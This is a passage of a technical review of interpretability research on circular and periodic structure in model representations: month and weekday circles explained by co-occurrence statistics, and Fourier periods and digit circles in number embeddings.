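The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues define it at the level of the whole network. Each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together single out one number. Networks that add angles and networks that add vectors both fit this description. Zhong and colleagues focus on how the network computes the result for one frequency, which is where the two methods differ. Nguyen (2026) cites the unified account but still describes Clock and Pizza as two solutions to the same task.

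Both sides accept that the embeddings are circular, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assume this when they predict the shapes inside the network. Adding two points on a circle produces a disc, whereas placing their coordinates side by side produces a torus. Even on their account, then, the same circle in W_E can lead to different internal geometries, although they regard these as different ways of reaching the same overall result.

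Examining W_U as well doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, because both algorithms compare their result with the sine and cosine of each candidate answer. Zhong and colleagues found matching circles in W_E and W_U, with the same spacing between consecutive numbers, in a network without attention that used the Pizza algorithm. The accompanying circles may be a better clue. All three of Model A's main circles have a strong accompanying circle. In the transformer with ordinary attention that adds modulo 113, none of the five frequencies in use is double another, even if mirror-image frequencies count as the same, and W_E has only one other strong frequency. At most one of its circles can therefore have a strong accompanying circle. This difference is only a hint, since Model A could almost do without its accompanying circles.

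Circles are not necessary for modular addition either, although Tan and colleagues call circular structure a robust regularity and cite seven studies, including the one by Zhong and colleagues. In that study, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that answered every validation question correctly met its criterion for circular embeddings. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some networks that did not meet the criterion had embeddings that looked like a line or a Lissajous curve in the leading components. These shares probably underestimate how common circles are, because the criterion requires the first four principal components to be almost pure waves, and PCA can mix two perfect circles of similar size.

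## Months and weekdays in language-model weights

Storing numbers on circles gives a network trained on modular addition the sines and cosines it needs. Language models learn to predict text, which contains little arithmetic with months, yet researchers keep finding months and weekdays on circles inside them, in calendar order. In superposition, the usual account of a model's features, a network fits many features into fewer dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* pointed out that this can't explain why the days of the week lie in order. There is now a good explanation for the months, based on how often words appear near one another.

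### How co-occurrence produces a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* measures the co-occurrence of the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text. Two words co-occur when they are at most 16 words apart, and closer pairs count for more. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j co-occur, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the entries of the normalised co-occurrence matrix are

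M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

An entry is 0 if two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, 1 if they co-occur three times as often, and −1 if they co-occur a third as often. Entries lie between −2 and 2, and those near 0 approximately equal log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)), the pointwise mutual information of the two words.

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word from these statistics alone and have no further layers. Their training approximately finds the vectors whose dot products match M* as closely as the number of dimensions, d, allows. The solution consists of the d strongest eigenvectors of M*. Coordinate μ of word i is

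W_iμ = Φ_iμ √|Λ_μ|,

where Λ_μ is the μth eigenvalue in order of size and Φ_iμ is word i's entry in the matching eigenvector.

The paper's central assumption, translation symmetry, is that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, once one allows for how common each month is:

P_ij = P_i P_j C(interval between i and j).

Relative to chance, December and January then co-occur as often as July and August. If d is large enough and M* has no negative eigenvalues, the dot products between the months' vectors equal the 12-by-12 block of M* for the months. This block is circulant, so the months lie on circles. The predicted coordinates of month j are

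√(1/6) · (√λ₁ cos(2πj/12), √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), √λ₂ cos(4πj/12), √λ₂ sin(4πj/12), …),

where λ_f is the eigenvalue of the block at frequency f. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the interval, the eigenvalues shrink as the frequency rises. The circle at frequency 1 is therefore the largest, which is why the first two principal components show the months in calendar order.

The researchers compute their word embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M*, so the circle follows from the statistics by algebra alone. Only the assumption about the text needs evidence. In Wikipedia, the block for the months is visibly close to circulant, with the roughly exponential decay mentioned earlier.

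The other conditions hold less well. M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and the paper gives this as the reason its formulas usually get the overall size of the circles wrong. The relative sizes appear to be right. The requirement on d is also unrealistic, since practical embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The circle might come from phrases such as "between March and April", which put neighbouring months side by side. To test this, the researchers replaced P_ij with P_i P_j for every pair of months. This sets all 144 entries of the months' block to zero, as though the months co-occurred exactly as often as chance predicts. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the full vocabulary of 25,000 words and ran PCA on the months, leaving out "May".

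After the researchers deleted the original co-occurrence values, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their dot products came close to the deleted values. The information must therefore also exist elsewhere in the matrix.

The paper's explanation is that many words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" show the opposite pattern. A month's position in the year can thus be inferred from the other words around it. The paper makes this precise with a latent variable, a quantity that isn't written in the data but influences it. Here it is the time of year, t. Word i has a peak time t_i, and its probability at time t is

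P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is a symmetric function that is highest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. If two words occur independently of each other once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(u) g(u + Δ). Co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the two peaks, which is the symmetry that the paper had previously assumed. It now applies to every seasonal word as well as to the months.

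Suppose each seasonal word's frequency follows a cosine wave over the year, 50% above its average at the peak and 50% below six months later. Then K is 0.125 cos(2πΔ/12), with Δ in months. Two words that peak at the same time co-occur 12.5% more often than chance, and two words that peak six months apart co-occur 12.5% less often.

These are weak effects, but they add up over many words. In an eigenvector v of M*, the entry for word i satisfies

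λ v_i = Σ_j M*_ij v_j.

Suppose 1,000 seasonal words, including the twelve months, are spread evenly over the year. The sum on the right-hand side for January then has 1,000 terms. Deleting the months' block removes only 12 of them and lowers the sum by about 1.2%, so January hardly moves. The deleted entries mainly affect much weaker eigenvectors, and an embedding with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words leaves out most of those.

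Smaller experiments support this account. Combining the twelve months with only ten strongly seasonal words, again with the months' own block set to zero, recovered the order of the months. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months had no clear order. The 100 most seasonal words gave a very accurate reconstruction. Adding either seasonal or random words reduced the error, but seasonal words reduced it faster.

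The researchers chose the seasonal words by measuring how strongly each word's similarity to the months rises and falls once over the year. This measurement already uses the calendar order, so it is not surprising that the chosen words can restore it. The experiment with all 25,000 words is better evidence because it involved no such selection.

Words also differ in many ways unrelated to the seasons, such as being singular or plural, and the paper extends its model to include these differences. If they affect co-occurrence independently of the time of year, the logarithms of the effects add, and the seasonal waves occupy separate eigenvectors. The circle is then unchanged, although it might not be among the leading components of the whole vocabulary.

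A circle of months can form even without any direct association between "March" and "April", so it reflects when in the year the text describes things happening. This is relevant to whether a circle means more than similarity between neighbours, although the circle is still a pattern of similarity.

### How regular the months are in real text

Storan and colleagues repeated the analysis of the months on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They also extended the theory from moving every month forward by the same number of places to any group of symmetries, meaning a set of rearrangements that can be combined and undone. They prove that if co-occurrence stays the same under such a group, the group determines the possible shapes of the embeddings, which are circles for shifts round a cycle, and the text determines only their sizes.

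To test the symmetry, they averaged the entries of M* at each interval and used these averages to predict the entry for each pair of months. The averages explained 87% of the variance. The remaining 13% helps to explain why the eigenvalues in each pair were unequal, such as 2.17 and 1.59 at frequency 1. Paired eigenvalues differ when co-occurrence depends on the time of year as well as the interval, for example if months around midsummer and midwinter are more closely associated with their neighbours than spring and autumn months are. Some of the difference could also be sampling noise, because Text8 has about 160 times fewer words than the Wikipedia corpus in the other study.

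"May" is the clearest exception to the symmetry. Only about 16% of the occurrences of "may" in text8 passed the filter for the month described earlier. The verb has little connection with other months, so it dilutes the month's statistics. Suppose the month co-occurs with "April" 20 times as often as chance predicts, and the verb exactly as often as chance predicts. The combined word then co-occurs with "April" only about 4.1 times as often as chance predicts, and the entry in M* falls from 1.81 to 1.22. Its entries with the other months fall too, so "may" appears less like a month than the rest.

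The filter raised the months' match with their predicted positions from 0.90 to 0.96. It probably exaggerates how often May co-occurs with months in general, because it selects for nearby numbers and other months. But it doesn't by design favor April over October, so it doesn't explain why May is in the right place on the circle.

A language model's row for "May" can reflect meanings other than the month even when the word is capitalised, since the verb can begin a sentence and "May" is also a surname.

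Storan and colleagues also treated the chords in 371 Bach chorales as words and counted which ones occurred close together. The leading circle followed the circle of fifths, in which the roots of neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart, rather than keyboard order, in which they are one semitone apart. This is the circle at frequency 5 for twelve items. The vectors matched the theoretical prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. The order round a circle therefore depends on which items occur together, and months fall in calendar order because nearby months are mentioned together.

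### Months that share dimensions

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* arrives at a similar explanation from the study of superposition. Its main network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The autoencoder stores one vector w_i for each word, with m coordinates, where m is much smaller than 10,000. It reconstructs word i as

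ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i),

where f_i is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, and b_i is a learned constant.

The sum over the other words is called interference. Interference can help when words are correlated, although earlier work on superposition treated it as noise that a network should minimise by keeping the vectors nearly perpendicular. A text that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive dot product between their vectors improves the reconstruction of "Christmas". If a text mentions all twelve months, as a table of dates might, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, so the autoencoder does not wrongly add that word.

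In an autoencoder with m = 1,000, the months' vectors formed a circle in calendar order when plotted on their first two principal components. "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they co-occur with, as one would expect if seasonal words and months share the same dimensions. PCA on the input data's twelve month columns also gave a circle, so the autoencoder had preserved a pattern already in the text. The researchers also trained autoencoders on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found an ordered circle of weekdays.

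Sharing dimensions also keeps the weights small. Twelve perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a total squared length of 12, whereas the best projection of twelve correlated features onto a plane has a total of 2. Weight decay therefore favours shared dimensions, as long as the correlations are strong enough to keep the reconstruction accurate.

The circle disappears when the autoencoder has enough dimensions. In a test with twelve artificial features correlated like the months, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in pairs of opposite vectors when it had six to ten, and as mutually perpendicular vectors when it had twelve. In the autoencoders trained on real text, the months also became perpendicular as m grew, while Roman numerals stayed in order.

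The two theories differ on whether the circle remains when vectors have more dimensions. In a word2vec-style model, dot products must match co-occurrence, so extra dimensions only improve the match and the circle remains. An autoencoder is trained only to reproduce its input, so similarity between words doesn't help once each word can have its own dimension. A language model's training is not exactly like either. Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, so most tokens must share dimensions, but frequent words such as the months could still overlap less with other tokens than rare words do. It is not yet known whether the months' circle is weaker in models with longer vectors.

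The same paper contains the only example here of a calendar circle in a transformer's unembedding weights. The researchers trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 16,000 words and vectors of length 768. They call it a two-layer model, but they describe a single block with one attention part and one feed-forward part. The model uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding, and PCA on these weights shows the months on a circle in calendar order.

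This transformer was trained to list, at every position, all the words that had appeared so far, rather than to predict the next word. This task is close to the autoencoder's and directly rewards learning which words occur together. The result shows that a circle can form in the tied weights of a network with attention. It is weaker evidence about models trained on next-token prediction, where the other words in a text matter only as far as they help predict the next one.

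The paper also distinguishes these circles from those in networks trained on modular addition. Each pair of numbers appears only once in that task, so the inputs have no correlations that could produce a circle, and the circle must come from the task itself. A circle in a language model could in principle come from either correlations in the text or the task the model learned. Since co-occurrence is enough to produce a circle of months, finding one is little evidence that the model has learned to do arithmetic with them.

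### Which published circles come from weights

The best-known calendar circles in large language models come from activations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. According to Michaud, a co-author, the researchers clustered sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small and inspected PCA plots of 500 clusters by eye. One cluster showed the weekdays and another the months. Among roughly 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, only the weekday and month clusters seemed clearly interesting, so such tidy circles may be uncommon.

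Later studies also used activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports circular representations of cyclic concepts such as months in Llama-3.1-8B, and *Spokes, not a Ring* examines the weekdays in the same model. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) shows the months in a loop, with June, July and August closer together than the winter months. Its plots use PHATE, a nonlinear method that, unlike PCA, can change the spacing between points, so the uneven spacing may not exist in the original vectors.

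No one appears to have published a plot of the month and weekday rows of W_E or W_U for a large pretrained model. This is surprising because the plot would take only a few lines of code and, as *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes, structure in these matrices influences every prediction.

The closest evidence comes from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. *Symmetry in language statistics* prompted the model with one month at a time, so it could distinguish the months only by their rows in W_E, and the vectors for all of them except "May" lay on a circle. But the paper recorded these vectors after each block, so even the earliest included the first block's contribution. The layers could build a circle from twelve different rows even if the rows themselves were not arranged in one.

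The evidence from simpler word vectors is mixed. The forum post *semantic phonons lattice vibrations in ai internals* examined 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, another method that learns from co-occurrence. The months formed a loose arc, with most of their order lost. The two plotted components explained 25.2% of the variance, not much more than the 18.2% expected for unrelated words. The weekdays did not form a proper circle either, although the plotted components explained 84.3% of their variance. Compass directions came closer to a circle. In the activations of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, all three sets of words formed recognisable circles. However, the post showed the best-fitting layer for each set and excluded the raw embeddings.

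The post attributes the poor circles in GloVe to its having only 300 dimensions for 400,000 words. This is plausible because a seasonal pattern survives only if it is among the strongest patterns in the entire vocabulary. A shortage of dimensions can therefore destroy a circle or preserve it, as it did when the researchers deleted the months' co-occurrences. GloVe's vocabulary is also lowercase, so its vectors for "may" and "march" combine the months with the verbs. The failure for weekdays is harder to explain this way. Writers may use Saturday and Sunday so differently from the working days that shifting the week by a day changes the statistics considerably.

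| Source | Weights or word vectors | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* | Months, in embeddings computed from Wikipedia | Months, in Gemma 2 2B |
| Storan and colleagues | Months, in embeddings computed from text8 | None for calendar words |
| *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* | Months and weekdays in autoencoders; months in a small tied transformer | None for calendar words |
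| *semantic phonons lattice vibrations in ai internals* | No clear circle of months or weekdays in GloVe | Months and weekdays, in Gemma 2B |
| *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* | None | Months and weekdays, in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |
| *Spokes, not a Ring* | None | Weekdays, in Llama-3.1-8B |

There is evidence for calendar circles in the weights of small models and in the activations of large ones. The theory makes it likely that large models also have them in their weights, but the GloVe results are a reason to check, especially for weekdays.

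### Would the two matrices show the same circle?

In a tied model, W_E and W_U have the same rows, apart from any scaling by the final normalisation. Word2vec is a useful comparison for untied models because it learns two tables, one for words and one for the words around them. *Symmetry in language statistics* shows that if the second table starts as a rotated copy of the first, the two end up with identical dot products between words, so their PCA plots agree. From other starting points, training can stretch one table in some direction and shrink the other to compensate, since only the products between the tables matter. A circle could then be elongated in one direction in W_E and in another in W_U.

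Co-occurrence counts also ignore word order, whereas a language model predicts what follows. In a model without layers, if the score of one month after another depends only on how many months later it is, the table of scores is circulant but need not be symmetric. If neither matrix is stretched relative to the other, both contain circles of the same size at each frequency, but one circle can be rotated relative to the other, as in the earlier example in which Monday's embedding aligns with Tuesday's unembedding. Separate PCA plots of the two matrices would look the same despite this rotation.

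Measurements on entire vocabularies suggest that W_E and W_U in real models differ by more than a rotation. Lopardo and colleagues looked for the rotation that best aligns the two matrices. If both had the same dot products between tokens, the average cosine between a token's embedding and unembedding after this rotation would be 1. It was 0.440 in the untied OLMo-1B and 0.456 in Pythia-2.8B. These averages cover all tokens, so the months could agree better or worse.

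Part of the difference comes from how far each matrix moves during training. After 20,000 steps, the rows of W_E in the untied OLMo-1B had an average cosine of about 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for W_U. If training adds components roughly perpendicular to the starting vectors, those components made up about a quarter of the squared length of a typical row in W_E and about two-thirds in W_U.

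Random starting vectors are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, so what remains of them mainly raises each month's similarity with itself. This lowers the circle's share of the variance, as in the earlier example with twelve months. The months' circle should therefore explain less of the variance in W_E than in W_U, at least early in training. The Pythia models are well suited to testing this because they have separate W_E and W_U matrices and each model has 154 public checkpoints from different stages of training.

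## Periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number embeddings

A single angle describes a month's place in the year, but a number has a size and a last digit, and its embedding can store both. The first principal components tend to capture size, so a circle of last digits may appear only in later components.

Suppose each number from 0 to 99 has three coordinates. The first rises by 0.05 with each number, and the other two place the last digit on a circle of radius 1. Consecutive numbers are about 12 times as far apart on the circle as along the line. But the steps along the line add up over a hundred numbers, so the line accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. A plot of the first two principal components shows a wavy line, and the circle appears only in a plot of the second and third.

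### Size first, periods later

Wennberg and Henter also plotted the ALBERT models' embeddings of the numbers 1 to 100 on their first two principal components. The numbers traced a horseshoe, roughly in order of size, with larger numbers closer together. This spacing resembles a logarithmic scale, and *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trains its probes to predict the logarithm of a number from a model's activations. The ALBERT plots show no circle of last digits. The last digit has a visible effect only in that round numbers lie nearer the middle, which Wennberg and Henter think may reflect how often round numbers occur in text.

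Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied a Fourier transform along the number line to the rows of GPT-2-XL's embedding matrix for the numbers 0 to 520. The power had clear peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models had similar peaks. This looks very different from the ALBERT result, but the two are compatible, because a plot of two principal components can fail to show periodic structure. ALBERT's embeddings may or may not have these periods.

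Periods of 2, 5 and 10 are related because any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The average embeddings of the ten last digits can form up to four circles, one for each of the first four periods. Period 2 gives only a line, with even numbers at one end and odd numbers at the other. Peaks at several of these periods can also have a single cause. If multiples of 10 stood out from all other numbers and nothing else varied, all five waves would be equally strong.

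Researchers can also look for the periods in later principal components. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) plotted 16 components of the number embeddings in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. In most models, the components rose and fell in regular waves along the number line. They then trained a probe that matches each embedding against a fixed set of sine and cosine waves. For most models, the probe identified held-out numbers almost perfectly, but its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order.

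The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose components showed little regularity and on which the probe did poorly. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any other model tested except Phi 4. Regular waves in W_E are therefore not necessary for accurate addition, though they may still help the models that have them. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe decoded four numbers incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999). Adjusting their embeddings to fit the pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%, although this tested only four tokens.

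Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, which makes the agreement look stronger. However, random sets of other tokens agreed much less across models.

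### The number helix

The best-known pictures of circular numbers come from activations. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), the number a has an activation of the form

h(a) ≈ C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix fitted by linear regression. With a single period, this curve is an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line. With four periods, all the circles share the same line. The formula has nine terms, but the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of them do anything.

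The researchers studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-J in the most detail. They worked mainly with the output of the first layer rather than the embeddings, because earlier research had found that this layer matters for numerical tasks. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rose almost linearly. When they included numbers up to 360, the component jumped at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

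The Fourier peaks depended on the range of numbers. There was a peak at period 2 for the numbers from 0 to 359, but not when the researchers added 360. A likely reason is that an alternating wave doesn't fit into 361 numbers a whole number of times, so its power splits between two neighbouring frequencies, which lowers the peak by about a third. Using a range whose length is a multiple of ten avoids this problem for periods of 2, 5 and 10. The period of 100 is less certain than the others because it completes only one turn over the numbers 0 to 99, and its sine wave overlaps with the linear trend.

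To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number. They replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the logit by 7.21. The real activation raised it by 8.34, a reconstruction from nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

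This is good evidence that GPT-J uses information captured by the helix when it adds. It is weaker evidence about W_E, because the helix fit the embeddings much less well than the first layer's output. The nine principal components did better than the helix for multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0, so the activations must also contain structure that the helix leaves out.

A model might use circles because a line is too sensitive to noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number activations, with an R² of 0.997, and tried to add numbers by adding points on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

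### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the same kind of activations as a set of circles, one for each digit. For each digit x of a number, they trained a probe P, a matrix with two rows, so that

P h ≈ (cos(2πx/10), sin(2πx/10)),

where h is the activation at the number's last token. The angle of P h then gives the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. From the third layer on, the probes recovered every digit correctly for an average of 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in other bases rarely exceeded 20%, and a single circle for all 2,000 numbers gave the right number less than 1% of the time.

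Mistral, like Gemma, splits numbers into single digits, so W_E has no row for 375. The layers must build the circles for the hundreds and tens digits as they process the number. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that in Gemma, the activations for the digits form a circle only in deeper layers.

Levy and Geva also ran PCA on Llama 3 8B's activations for the numbers 0 to 999. In the second layer, the first two components showed two half circles, a small one for the numbers below 100 at the edge of a larger one. In the fifth layer, a full circle of tens digits appeared only after they averaged the activations for all numbers with the same tens digit, which removed the influence of the hundreds digit.

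The tens circle differs slightly from the helix's circle of period 100. On the tens circle, 30 and 39 share a point, and 40 is 36 degrees away, whereas on the helix's circle each number is 3.6 degrees from the next. The two circles are hard to tell apart in practice because about 97% of the variance of an ideal tens circle lies at period 100.

Changing a digit circle can change the model's answer. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activation along the two directions of one digit's probe. This moves the point halfway around the circle, so a tens digit of 7 should become 2 and the answer 325. The model gave the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases and a close one in about half. Replacing the number at random would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time. Most edits did not produce the exact answer, probably because the model also represents the number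 in another form or has already passed it on by the layer Levy and Geva changed.

### A peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues asked what Fourier peaks in number embeddings mean. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including non-transformers such as Mamba and xLSTM. The same peaks appeared in GloVe and FastText word vectors, and in raw counts of how often each number occurs in text.

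They then trained several models of up to about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. For the last digit (the remainder after division by 10), Cohen's κ was 85 for a transformer, which means the probe got about 87% of last digits right, and 78 for Gated DeltaNet, a recent kind of recurrent network. For an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, the probe did no better than chance, although the LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's.

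A theorem in the paper explains how this can happen. Take N numbers, where N is a multiple of T, and sort them into T classes by their remainder after division by T. Let Φ_T be the total power at periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on. Fu and colleagues show that the variance among the average embeddings of the T classes is proportional to Φ_T. The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance.
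- However large Φ_T is, there are embeddings from which the best linear classifier does almost no better than chance.

Power at the right periods is thus necessary but not sufficient. The proof that it is necessary relies on all the classes having the same average, which makes logistic regression, the probe used in the paper, no better than guessing. A hand-picked boundary can sometimes do better. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even and odd numbers both average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but a boundary at 0 still classifies four of the six correctly.

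For the second part, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with a single coordinate. They write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m is the number of complete cycles below n, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

With T = 10, the number 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. The constant A separates different last digits, while B spreads out numbers with the same last digit. Φ_T depends only on A, because changing B moves the averages of all ten classes by the same amount. With A = 5 and the numbers 0 to 999, the effect of B is as follows:

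| B | Power at period 10, relative to neighbouring frequencies | Best accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | About 2.8 million | 100% |
| 1 | 2,500 | 14.5% |
| 31 | 2.6 | About 10.9% |

When B is 0.03, the hundred numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, with no other numbers among them. When B is 1, they range from 35 to 134 and mix with numbers ending in every other digit. Fu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 0.03 and 31, but the middle row, where B is 1, is more striking because its peak is very large yet nearly useless for telling the last digits apart. At 31, the peak hardly stands out from its neighbours.

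Real embeddings have many coordinates, so the classes can be distinguished if they separate along some direction in which the numbers within each class vary little. The highest ratio of between-class to within-class variation along any direction was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The spectrum can't show this difference because power is summed over all coordinates.

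### What makes last digits readable

Fu and colleagues next changed the training text to test which parts of it the transformer needs. In one version, they limited how many tokens of context the model could use. In another, they divided the text into segments, capped how many numbers each could contain, and restricted the model's context to the current segment. They also replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers taken in order from elsewhere, which kept the number sequences realistic but separated them from their original surrounding words. Finally, they replaced every number independently at random, preserving only how often each number occurred overall.

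| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | Chance |

The Fourier spectra were nearly the same in every version, so number frequencies alone are enough to produce the peaks. One likely reason is that these models tie their embedding matrices, so a number's row also helps determine how often the model predicts it. Some direction in the embeddings must then follow the frequencies, including their rises at round numbers.

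Readable last digits require more than this. The low score for swapped numbers suggests that the words around a number provide important information, perhaps because prices, dates and ages favour different numbers. Other nearby numbers also help, since κ rises from 45.0 to 77.2 when the limit per segment is raised from one number to eight. Even with one number per segment, the transformer did better than word2vec, which scored 29.3 on the same text.

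Architecture made a larger difference than the training algorithm. The LSTM failed with both 4 and 12 layers, so depth wasn't the cause. Adding residual connections like a transformer's raised the LSTM's κ from chance to 85 for even and odd numbers and to 39 for last digits. Changing the training algorithm from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's score for last digits from 72.1 to 85.4, but lowered the score of Mamba-2, another recurrent design, from 80.1 to 76.7.

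Fu and colleagues probed eight large pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters. In all eight, κ was at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Scores for other divisors varied more. For division by 3, they were at chance in GPT-2 but almost perfect in Llama 3 8B, and only DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, did well on division by 7, with a κ of 84.4. These scores are much better evidence of numerical structure in the weights than the peaks are, although classes can be separable without forming a circle.

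Readable remainders may also make arithmetic easier to learn. When Fu and colleagues trained two of their models further on adding six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the model first trained on the original text learned considerably faster than the one first trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But random replacement also removes everything else that text teaches about numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders.

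### Why the tokenizer matters for addition

Models can also develop these periods without reading any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, using Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits numbers above 999 into groups of three digits. In 457,812 + 310,455 = 768,267, for example, the last groups add up to 1,267. The model must output 267 and carry 1 to the next group. Each output token is therefore

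c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

which is the kind of task that produced circles in the small modular-addition networks.

If both numbers and their sum are below 1,000, each is a single token and the sum does not wrap around. The equation 412 + 305 = 717 holds modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 and modulo any larger number, so such examples do not favor a particular period.

The results match this reasoning. On additions of up to nine digits, both training algorithms produced sharp peaks and almost perfect κ for division by 2, 5 and 10. On single-token additions, the peaks varied with the training algorithm and the random seed, and κ stayed near chance. One of these models still learned to add numbers it hadn't seen in training, so it must use a method that doesn't rely on separable last digits in the embeddings.

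To test directly for a circle, Fu and colleagues also trained a probe to project these embeddings onto a plane with the last digits evenly spaced by angle. On held-out numbers, the probe identified 84% of last digits for the model trained on long additions and 11% for the one trained on short additions.

Zhou and colleagues had already seen a similar failure with single tokens. When they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on additions of numbers up to 260, its embeddings developed no periodic peaks and it reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for a pretrained copy. GPT-2-small reached only 54.0% from scratch, but it reached 100% with each of five random seeds when it used fixed pretrained embeddings and all other weights started at random. The number embeddings that a model learns from text are useful for addition, but they encode size as well as periods, and this experiment doesn't separate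 the effects of the two.

To test the tokenizer's effect more directly, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model learned the usual periods when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. The second tokenizer needs far more number tokens, so each one appears less often in training, which could also have contributed to the failure.

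It is less clear why addition modulo 1,000 should favour periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that separating the remainders modulo 1,000 requires power at periods that divide 1,000. With 1,000 numbers, however, every frequency has such a period, so this doesn't explain the preference for short ones. The margin between the right answer and the closest wrong one may matter more. On a circle of period 10, the closest wrong digit scores 0.81 when the right one scores 1, whereas on a circle of period 1,000 the closest wrong number scores 0.99998. Short periods can therefore determine the last digit without large weights, and other waves can determine the rest of the number.

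The periods also depend on the base the numbers are written in. Fu and colleagues repeated the six-digit additions in bases 10, 15 and 16. In base 10, the probes were perfect for division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they were perfect for division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

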